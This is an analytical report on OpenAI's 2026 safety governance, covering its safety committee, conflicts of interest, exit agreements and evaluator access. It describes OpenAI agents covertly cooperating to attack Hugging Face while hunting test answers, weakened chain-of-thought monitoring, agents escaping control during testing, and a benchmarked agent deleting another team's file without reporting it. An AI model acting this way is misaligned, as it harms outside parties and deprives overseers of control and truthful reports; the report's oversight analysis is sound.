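OpenAI said on July 21 that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee was the obvious choice, but its role was awkward because a thorough investigation would have to examine why the board's own oversight hadn't caught the problem.

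By August 18, members of Congress had demanded urgent action, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own investigation. These publications answered many questions about the agents, but in September Not For Private Gain was still asking what OpenAI had told the committee and what the committee had done about it.

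### The decision to release Astra

On August 7, while the investigation was under way, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. Astra hadn't taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for models at this level during development, even if nobody plans to release them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

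On August 18 OpenAI went further and paused some AI training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered the pause and the new security rules OpenAI had written after the attack. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company wanted to be extremely confident that it understood what its models could do. Some work on Astra already met the rules, but OpenAI kept a significant number of training and testing jobs on hold until they did too. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, and on September 1 it said it planned to release Astra "soon".

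OpenAI had released Astra by September 14, less than six weeks after its first public warning. To its credit, the company had by then postponed work on a valuable model for a safety reason and told the public why. It is much less clear that the committee deserves credit. Axios attributed the slowdown to the framework, which the company's managers apply. The Astra delay also can't be one of the two formal delays Kolter described, because he testified about those in May.

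Under California's terms, Astra's release should have needed the committee's approval. The public record doesn't show whether the committee insisted on the August slowdown, added conditions of its own in September, or accepted what managers proposed. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had delayed releases or required safeguards.

The group also objected to the framework itself. OpenAI was supposed to review it at least once a year but had last revised it in April 2025. The framework contained no safeguards for models at the critical level because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. The company chose isolated test environments, tighter network access, encryption and extra monitoring for Astra, and said it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain said these measures were "being improvised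 at the moment of need". Without a written standard to hold managers to, Kolter's committee has to judge safeguards that managers are choosing as they go.

OpenAI had also published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow its own framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's new framework omits the promise to stop development at the critical level. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI releases, so it would not have covered much of what went wrong in July.

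Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the same law when it released Astra. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and the group said it hadn't done so for Astra. In February, a watchdog had said that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, broke the law, and OpenAI disputed that accusation.

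Astra may also have been harder to monitor than earlier models. The Information reported on September 1 that the model used a technique that made it cheaper and more capable but weakened oversight of its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI at the time, later wrote that he had worked on finding out why chain-of-thought monitoring had become less effective in "Astra-class models", so the decline was real, whatever its cause. The committee would have had good reason to ask about this before approving the release, because the company's monitors had missed an attack two months earlier.

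### Staff, time and disclosure

Not For Private Gain's September report graded each of OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware. Its writers work at two advocacy groups that have campaigned for stronger nonprofit control, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and they finished the report before Christiano's appointment and Astra's release. These are the grades that bear most directly on Kolter's committee.

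| Promise | Grade | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face incident and others |
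| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known staff for oversight |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | OpenAI hadn't yet chosen one |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | OpenAI hadn't yet published one |

I think the grade for resources matters most. The committee's part-time members still had no known staff of their own, and the Foundation had no chief executive. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the recapitalization, to work on grants and general operations.

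Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". An oversight committee doesn't need its own researchers. His remark about the company is more worrying, because he chairs a board that is supposed to supervise the company's safety decisions.

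OpenAI could answer that the committee can draw on the company's 200 or so safety staff. The agreement on sharing staff isn't public, so the committee may be getting more help than outsiders can see. But the careers of borrowed staff would still depend on the managers whose decisions they were checking, so a few analysts employed by the Foundation would help more than a larger number from OpenAI.

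Nathan Calvin of Encode, who co-wrote the report, had set a similar condition a year earlier, when he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, especially if it could hire staff. Calvin is hardly a neutral observer, since OpenAI had sent a subpoena to his home while defending itself against Musk. But he thought Kolter was a good choice for chair, and his objection in 2026 was about the committee's resources.

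The yearly report would be a natural place for OpenAI to reply. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain what counts as a safety decision, how it informed the committee about incidents, and what money and staff the committee received. It also asked OpenAI to promise that the committee's contractual rights would survive the company's planned sale of shares to the public, which OpenAI expected in 2027 or sooner. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has published it. The report only has to describe progress toward the mission, so it could meet that requirement while barely mentioning Kolter's committee.

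### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and isn't a professor. He was also advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He kept that job, but the Foundation said his work there would exclude all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI.

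In his statement on joining, Christiano said he now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The first part of his argument was that AI systems might soon do all the work of AI research, and each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. He believed six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade.

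Second, companies train their agents to collect as much reward as they can. That might teach an agent to seek power, resist human control and hide what it has done when doing so earns reward. Christiano had long considered this possible in theory, and he said recent incidents suggested the risk was more than theoretical.

Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his numbers imply that he expects the risk to rise to roughly 6% in each of the later years. He warned against reading this much precision into them, because they were subjective estimates meant to convey roughly how big he thought the problem was.

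Christiano joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said a developer could improve its safeguards, slow down when necessary and share evidence about its risks, even before governments coordinated. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgment and experience in government would strengthen the committee's oversight.

Christiano's appointment fills an obvious gap. Kolter's best-known research is about people who trick a model into misbehaving, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without anyone tricking them. Christiano has spent much of his career studying how models might act against their developers' wishes.

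News reports disagreed about his position. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The Foundation's notice, which is the better source, makes him a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore count as the second nonprofit-only director that the states required by late October. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that graded the company a year after the recapitalization, agreed that the appointment met the requirement, "but just barely", and said the timing looked like a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack.

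That may be right about the timing, but the appointment changed the committee more than the board. Only two of the Foundation's eleven directors now have no seat on the company's board, but they hold two of the five seats on Kolter's committee if its three other members have stayed. They would still need a third vote for a majority.

### Dismissals, outside assessors and a lawsuit

In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. About a week later they wrote to Kolter's committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking the story about Astra's reasoning and said they believed their contacts with outside organisations had been part of their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three feared that their abrupt dismissal would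 make colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

The letter gives only their side and says other versions were circulating. It is unclear whether the committee could have done anything about the firings. OpenAI might call a dismissal a personnel matter, but the committee could argue that losing the main contact for a safety investigation is a safety matter.

The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. He made it after a similar pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot.

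Apollo Research has the broadest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing or internal use, and check whether anyone would notice. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study how the models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

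These terms fall well short of what most employees get. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

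OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the company had chosen credible partners but hadn't kept Altman's promise. He also quoted Apollo's publication rules, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

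Even limited access could be valuable to Kolter's committee. The assessors are looking at training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began, and their findings won't come only from the managers the committee oversees. But the two pilots with announced lengths last six weeks and four months, and the committee will need a more permanent arrangement because it has to approve releases for years.

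By mid-November, California had sued both OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had refused to give investigators full details. The suit is particularly awkward for the Foundation because California had agreed to the recapitalization on the understanding that the Foundation's committee would oversee safety. To show how serious the danger was, the state's lawyers quoted a warning about losing control of AI that matches word for word the one Christiano published when he joined that committee.

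## Pay, shares and outside companies

Kolter's committee can delay a model that OpenAI wants to sell, and OpenAI's business has paid him for sitting on the board. Such pay is normal for a director, but it is one of several financial ties a professor can have to a lab. A salary or a director's fee ends with the position, and the fee is often a fixed sum. Employees may also hold shares, which are worth more if the company does well. A professor may also own or advise an outside company that sells to labs.

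Much less is public about these professors' finances than about their jobs. The third column of this table lists what is usual for each role, and a particular person's arrangement may differ.

| Role | Documented | Usual for the role | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aaronson, contractor at OpenAI | Paid by OpenAI, held no shares | Pay for a fixed term | The amount |
| Barak, staff at OpenAI | The job | Salary and shares | His pay and any shares |
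| Grosse, staff at Anthropic | The job | Salary and shares | His pay and any shares |
| Kolter, director at OpenAI | $53,494 for part of 2024 | A fixed fee | Later fees and any shares |
| Kolter, co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI | The titles | Founder's shares | His stake and pay |
| Kolter, chief expert at Bosch | The title | Salary or consulting fee | His pay and hours |

### What OpenAI pays its directors

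The nonprofit's 2024 tax filing, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists Kolter as working five hours a week. The nonprofit paid him nothing. The $53,494 came from "related organizations", and all the ones listed in the filing are OpenAI's own companies. So the business paid Kolter for overseeing it, though the filing doesn't specify which company paid him.

Kolter joined in August, so the money covers less than five months. D'Angelo and Taylor served all year and received $140,000 each. Kolter got about 38% of that for about 40% of the year, so he doesn't seem to have earned much extra for chairing the safety committee. At five hours a week, $140,000 a year comes to about $540 an hour. But the filing lists five hours for every outside director, which suggests the figure is a rough standard entry, and Kolter may work far longer when a release is due.

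Most of OpenAI's outside directors were paid nothing before 2024, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's filings back to 2016. They included Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and D'Angelo, the three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

It's unclear whether Kolter has any OpenAI shares. The filing reports that three of the 12 people it lists received "profits interests" in 2024, which pay out only if the company grows after the grant, but it doesn't identify the three. The testimony that Not For Private Gain quoted from *Musk v. Altman* covers the committee's delays and doesn't mention Kolter's fees or shares.

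OpenAI's nonprofit also funded research at the professors' universities. In 2024 it gave about $4.7 million in Superalignment grants to 12 universities, including $950,000 to Carnegie Mellon, $518,000 to Harvard and $180,000 to UT Austin. The filing doesn't name the researchers, so it gives no basis for linking these grants to Kolter, Barak or Aaronson. The sums are tiny compared with a university's budget, but $950,000 could fund several doctoral students for years.

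### How staff shares work

Before the recapitalization, OpenAI's employees held capped claims on its profits. They now hold ordinary shares, whose value has no cap. Grants at technology companies typically vest over four years, which means the employee earns a portion each month or quarter and loses the rest on leaving. Many companies also make new hires wait before the first portion vests. OpenAI reportedly dropped its six-month wait in December 2025.

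Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange, so staff usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares held for at least two years. Anthropic reportedly ran a smaller buyback that year, with a limit of $2 million per person, and arranged a larger sale in 2026. The company decides when to hold a sale and who can take part, which gives it some power even over people who have left. OpenAI's planned stock market listing would reduce that power.

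Here is an illustrative example, which isn't based on any professor's contract. A researcher joins OpenAI in October 2025, when the company is worth $500 billion, and receives shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. In March 2026 investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The existing shares were therefore worth $730 billion, 46% more than in October if OpenAI issued no others in between. The researcher's grant is now worth $2.92 million. If the price stays there and the researcher resigns after a year, the result is:

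- shares kept: 1/4 × $2.92 million = $730,000
- shares lost: 3/4 × $2.92 million = $2.19 million

If the researcher stayed instead, and delaying a dangerous model would cut the share price by 5%, the delay would reduce the value of the whole grant by $146,000, more than a year of Kolter's fees at the 2024 rate. A director on a fixed fee would lose nothing from the same delay, unless they lost their seat over it.

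### Gray Swan and its tracker

In January 2026 Kolter's website listed him as a chief expert at Robert Bosch LLC, part of the German engineering group, and as co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, a security company. It isn't clear whether he still holds both roles. Bosch doesn't compete with OpenAI to build frontier models, so the Bosch role probably creates few conflicts beyond the demands on his time.

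Gray Swan's business is much closer to his committee work. Its sales page *Research-First AI Security* describes a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers that sells testing and protection to businesses using AI and to "the frontier labs building it". The company sells labs credibility as well as information, since another sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers findings that labs can cite in a model card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks.

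Gray Swan has worked with at least two of the labs it ranks. It tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview resisted malicious instructions hidden in the model's input, according to the web profile *gray swan*. OpenAI's January 2025 safety report on o3-mini included results from a Gray Swan test, when Kolter was already on OpenAI's board. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 contest with prize money from "leading AI labs", without naming them. How much OpenAI has paid Gray Swan, if anything, isn't public.

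On December 1, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that covers 17 benchmarks and includes OpenAI's models. The benchmark that drew the most attention measures reward hacking, or how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

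InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also notes that the attack on Hugging Face was reward hacking, since OpenAI's agents had been looking for the answers to a hacking test.

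A single scenario could account for Claude's whole deficit of 3.3 percentage points against Astra. A model's score is its average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash would take at least 16 scenarios to produce. Gray Swan has a good reason for keeping the tasks private, which is to keep them out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether one odd scenario decided the order at the top.

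Kolter has reason to welcome a good score for Astra, because it helps the company on whose nonprofit board he sits and reflects well on the committee he chairs. Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to please OpenAI and every other lab that might hire it. Someone who wanted to help OpenAI could choose scenarios its models handle well or define cheating narrowly, without making up any scores.

There is no evidence that Kolter or OpenAI influenced the scores, and it isn't clear whether Kolter worked on the tracker. Gray Swan published very poor results for Google's and xAI's models even though both companies could be customers. OpenAI also did well in a separate Gray Swan contest in November, where people tried to make models break their rules without knowing which model they were attacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The contest measured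 resistance to attack rather than honesty on a task, so it only weakly supports Astra's score.

The tracker has an independence policy, but its front page shows OpenAI's scores without mentioning that Kolter sits on the company's board. A sentence saying so beside the scores would let readers judge for themselves.

In 2024, critics objected that Dan Hendrycks was advising Gray Swan while supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that could have created demand for safety audits. The company responded that it took no position on the bill and wouldn't design products to meet its audit requirements. Hendrycks also announced that he would give up his shares in the company, which removed the financial conflict.

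### Rules on conflicts of interest

OpenAI's directors must disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a form about them every year, according to the 2024 tax filing. The board's audit committee oversees the policy, but OpenAI hasn't published its details, so outsiders don't know when a director has to leave the room or abstain from a vote. The nonprofit also said in the filing that it had no reportable business dealings with its directors or companies they controlled. That statement covers only the nonprofit's own dealings, so it wouldn't reveal a contract between Gray Swan and OpenAI's business.

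Directors have abstained in at least one known case. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in *Musk v. Altman* about a proposal for OpenAI to buy power from Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had a financial interest in Helion. Local News Matters (2026) reported that they disclosed this interest to the board and didn't vote on the deal.

Kolter could handle a contract with Gray Swan in the same way. Committee discussions about whether a model needs more outside testing are harder, because a demand for more tests could create business for companies like his. This interest favours caution, which may suit the public, but the other members would still need to know about it. If Kolter withdrew from every such discussion, the committee would lose its best-known expert on the subject. He could instead take part in deciding how much testing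 a model needs and leave the choice of testers to others.

Kolter isn't the only member of the committee with an outside interest. Not For Private Gain found commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the ten directors it examined. One was D'Angelo, whose company, Quora, buys OpenAI's models for its chatbot platform, Poe. A delayed OpenAI release could affect Quora's products. Kolter wasn't among the six, although Gray Swan sells to frontier labs.

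In the United States, professors with federal research grants generally have to tell their university about outside pay and shares related to their research. The university then decides how to manage any conflict of interest. It can require public disclosure, bring in independent reviewers, change the research plan, or tell the professor to sell the shares or leave the project. Such a review might protect a Carnegie Mellon student from being steered towards work that benefits Gray Swan, but it gives the university no say over Kolter's vote on an OpenAI model.

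People who test AI models have started to write stricter rules for themselves. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum asked that labs not own or govern the evaluators they let inside, or do other significant business with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they are evaluating. These conditions are for evaluators working inside labs, so they don't apply to a public ranking. Gray Swan might struggle to meet the condition about other business, because it also sells labs protection for their models. Kolter's position is the reverse of the one the letter describes, since he is a founder of the testing company and helps govern the lab.

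Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that even the forum's longer standard has large gaps. It doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and it can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. That wish would affect Gray Swan even if Kolter left OpenAI.

### How shares might affect judgment

Shares could bias even an honest researcher. Safety decisions often depend on ambiguous evidence, such as a test result just below a threshold, and people tend to find reasons for the conclusion that suits them. A researcher with $2 million in unvested shares has a financial incentive to see that result as reassuring and not to resign over it, but may sincerely believe the money had no influence. The shares could also affect the much earlier choice of which risks to study.

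Shares can also encourage caution. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, new laws and a collapse in the share price, and someone whose shares vest over four years should worry about that more than someone on a three-month contract. But the share price reflects only the company's losses. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who don't own shares in the company.

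Tenure gives Barak and Grosse a salary to fall back on, but it doesn't protect any unvested shares. Once shares have vested, a researcher can resign without losing them, though their value still depends on the company. OpenAI's exit agreements once put even vested shares at risk for former employees who criticised the company.

Disclosure lets people discount advice from someone with a stake in the matter, but they may not discount it enough. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When the experimenters disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't fully correct for it. The experiment was very different from a safety review by experts who know each other,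 but it suggests that disclosure is most useful when someone else can check the work.

A pledge to donate shares takes away most of the personal gain, but the donor still has a reason to want a higher share price, because it means more money for causes they care about. That reason may be strong if they think those causes save lives. Holding no shares, as Aaronson did at OpenAI, avoids the problem altogether.

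## Publishing, public criticism and the independence of research

Shares give a researcher a financial reason to keep quiet, and a contract can add a legal one. Frontier labs normally make staff sign a confidentiality agreement, which covers facts the company hasn't made public and usually still applies after they leave. A researcher who learns that an unreleased model completed three of ten hacking tasks can't publish that result, but can still argue that labs should test models' hacking abilities for longer before release.

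Companies also review papers before their researchers submit them. This protects trade secrets, but it also lets a company hold back results that would embarrass it or help a competitor, and readers seldom learn of the papers it stopped. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. That December, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, one of its economists, had left after telling colleagues that the team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of the team's work.

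A non-disparagement agreement restricts opinions as well as facts. People who have signed one can't criticise the company, even by repeating what newspapers have already reported.

Ordinary loyalty can have much the same effect without a contract, because a researcher who criticizes a product launch has to keep working with the people who built the product. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said in 2024 that lab leaders usually let staff voice worries about AI risk in public as long as they didn't share confidential information. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected leaks.

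### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, days after Leike and Sutskever resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, was one of the few who refused to sign. He understood from the paperwork that he had 60 days to sign or lose his equity. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

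Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, that the company had never carried it out, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents containing the provision, signed by senior executives including Altman. OpenAI backed down within about a week. beSpacific's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* reproduces a spokesperson's statement that the company had released all former employees from the clause and removed it from future exit paperwork. Confidentiality agreements stayed in force, and in July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

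Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. That summer, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said people who had signed them were free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking labs to give up non-disparagement clauses and to let staff report risks anonymously to boards and regulators. The four who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names, evidently because they didn't think it was safe to complain even after the company had dropped its clause.

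Aaronson was still at OpenAI at the time. When a reader of his blog asked about his own contract, he answered that, as far as he knew, he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement or a nondisclosure agreement whose existence he had to keep secret. The ordinary nondisclosure agreement he signed in 2022 was public knowledge. Another reader, who said he had himself turned down a consulting agreement because it contained a non-disparagement term, praised Aaronson for keeping his right to speak.

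Aaronson used that right mildly. In two years at OpenAI, he wrote, he had never found a smoke-filled room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. Several readers objected that nobody would have invited him into such a room. He agreed that he couldn't rule out its existence, but he thought nearly everyone at the company sincerely wanted AI to benefit humanity. If AI might cause a catastrophe, he thought it was reasonable to hold OpenAI to extraordinarily high ethical standards and to criticise it for falling short. If not, he thought OpenAI compared well with ordinary companies. He found the company's critics most persuasive when they granted that its employees meant well and argued that this might not be enough.

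The agreements also left the public record incomplete. Christiano signed the standard one when he left OpenAI in 2021, but he didn't discuss it publicly until readers questioned him in September 2026, more than two years after the company released former staff from the agreements. He disagreed with his critics about what the agreement meant legally and in practice, and said he held no OpenAI equity.

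### What the professors have said

Barak has written more for the public than the other professors who still work at labs. His sharpest criticism was of a competitor, xAI. In July 2025, after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages, he said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a rival, but called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He complained in particular that xAI had published no safety report and no information about tests for dangerous abilities. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI and Google had also released models before publishing their safety reports, so OpenAI was open to a milder form of the same complaint.

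He has been gentler about OpenAI. When it launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social media app, TechCrunch quoted him as feeling both worried and excited. He thought it was "premature to congratulate ourselves" on avoiding the problems of deepfakes and other social media apps, but he didn't say OpenAI should have held Sora 2 back.

A few months later, Barak defended his employer in a much bigger dispute, after OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply its models to the Pentagon. Hours earlier, Anthropic had refused terms that it feared would allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Barak argued that OpenAI's contract protected against both better than Anthropic's arrangements did, according to Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying about the company's Pentagon deal*.

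Some of his colleagues disagreed openly. Before the deal, 96 OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging their leaders to keep refusing such uses, Gizmodo reported. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar (2026), Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Altman moved to amend the contract in response to the criticism, but a robotics manager resigned over the deal in early March, according to AFP's *OpenAI robotics manager resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). McLaughlin still worked at OpenAI in late July, so Barak could presumably have objected too, and the simplest explanation for his defence of the deal is that he believed it.

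His longer essays deal with AI risk in general. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) he argued that the problem of AI safety won't solve itself, but that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He wrote *You Will Be OK* (2026) to reassure young readers who were frightened about the future. In January 2026 he also published comments on Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its model should behave and why. He had already argued in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) for AI systems that follow people's instructions, whereas Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment.

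Grosse's public statements are mostly about research. He told the University of Toronto that academics can look past short-term incentives and ask how to make AI safe over the long run. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) he outlined the evidence that might show a very capable model wouldn't sabotage its developers' work. Outsiders could use those sketches to judge Anthropic's later claims about its own models, but writing down a standard is very different from telling the company it has failed to meet one.

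Kolter has said little about his committee's business, which a company director would normally keep confidential. But he disclosed the two formal delays when he had to testify under oath.

### Reasons for silence

A researcher who never criticises an employer may be afraid to, or may have nothing to complain about. Outsiders can't tell which from the silence alone, but further evidence could help.

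| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The researcher agrees with the company | The same views before taking the job and after leaving it |
| Confidentiality | Silence about internal facts, but criticism of decisions that are already public |
| Fear of losing a job, shares or access | Franker criticism after leaving or selling the shares |
| A preference for arguing in private | Memos, votes or testimony that record objections |
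| Little taste for public argument | Silence about rival companies as well |

Kolter's record is consistent with his being bound by confidentiality, since he answered once a court asked. The idea that Aaronson simply agreed with OpenAI fits his record fairly well, since he said much the same about the watermark after leaving as he had while working there.

Barak is harder to judge. He has criticised a rival more strongly than his own company, as someone acting from loyalty or fear would, but xAI's conduct that summer was also unusually bad. His essays are only a partial test of whether the job changed his opinions, because they can't show what he decided not to write. In November 2022, more than a year before he joined OpenAI, he co-wrote a long post arguing that AI would change the world but wouldn't take it over by out-planning people, so his doubts about the most extreme scenarios can't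 have come from his salary.

Achiam gave a clearer sign of fear in October 2025, when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups, one of which had gone to Nathan Calvin's home. He said he was doing so at possible risk to his whole career. He kept his job too, and was still listed at the company the next July. But junior colleagues probably noticed that a senior employee saw such criticism as a possible risk to his career, and they will also have noticed when OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni a year later.

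On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A copy of its much-cited signature page, saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The named signatories include Barak, Bowman and Dragan but not Grosse, Duvenaud, Madry or Kolter.

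We can infer very little from the missing names. Duvenaud and Madry had left their labs, and Kolter has never been an employee. Grosse could have signed, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an estimate that only 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had done so by that evening, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's. Grosse may have signed anonymously or later, since Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days afterwards.

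OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so signing it did not defy either company. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, among the signers. Pachocki went further in a September essay, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), writing that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Lab employees can evidently issue grave warnings about the whole industry. Saying that one's own company should not have released a particular model takes more courage, and would best show a professor's independence.

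### Studies of industry influence

Medicine has the best evidence on whether company money changes research. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 studies comparing company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. So if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors had favourable results and 50 had favourable conclusions, the figures for company-sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67.

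The sponsored studies didn't do worse on the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. Sponsors may have affected the results through choices those checks miss. For example, a company can test its drug against a low dose of a competitor's, or publish only the trials that went well.

AI safety researchers could do much the same by comparing a new method with a weak alternative. But nobody can calculate a figure comparable to the 27% for AI safety, because the field has too few company and independent studies of the same methods. The few cases in this report are mixed. The outside researchers who tested influence functions in 2024 judged them more harshly than Grosse's team had. But Barak's team published tests in which monitors did worse with confessions, the team's own method, than with the model's chain of thought, a result that a company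 intent on promoting the method might have left out.

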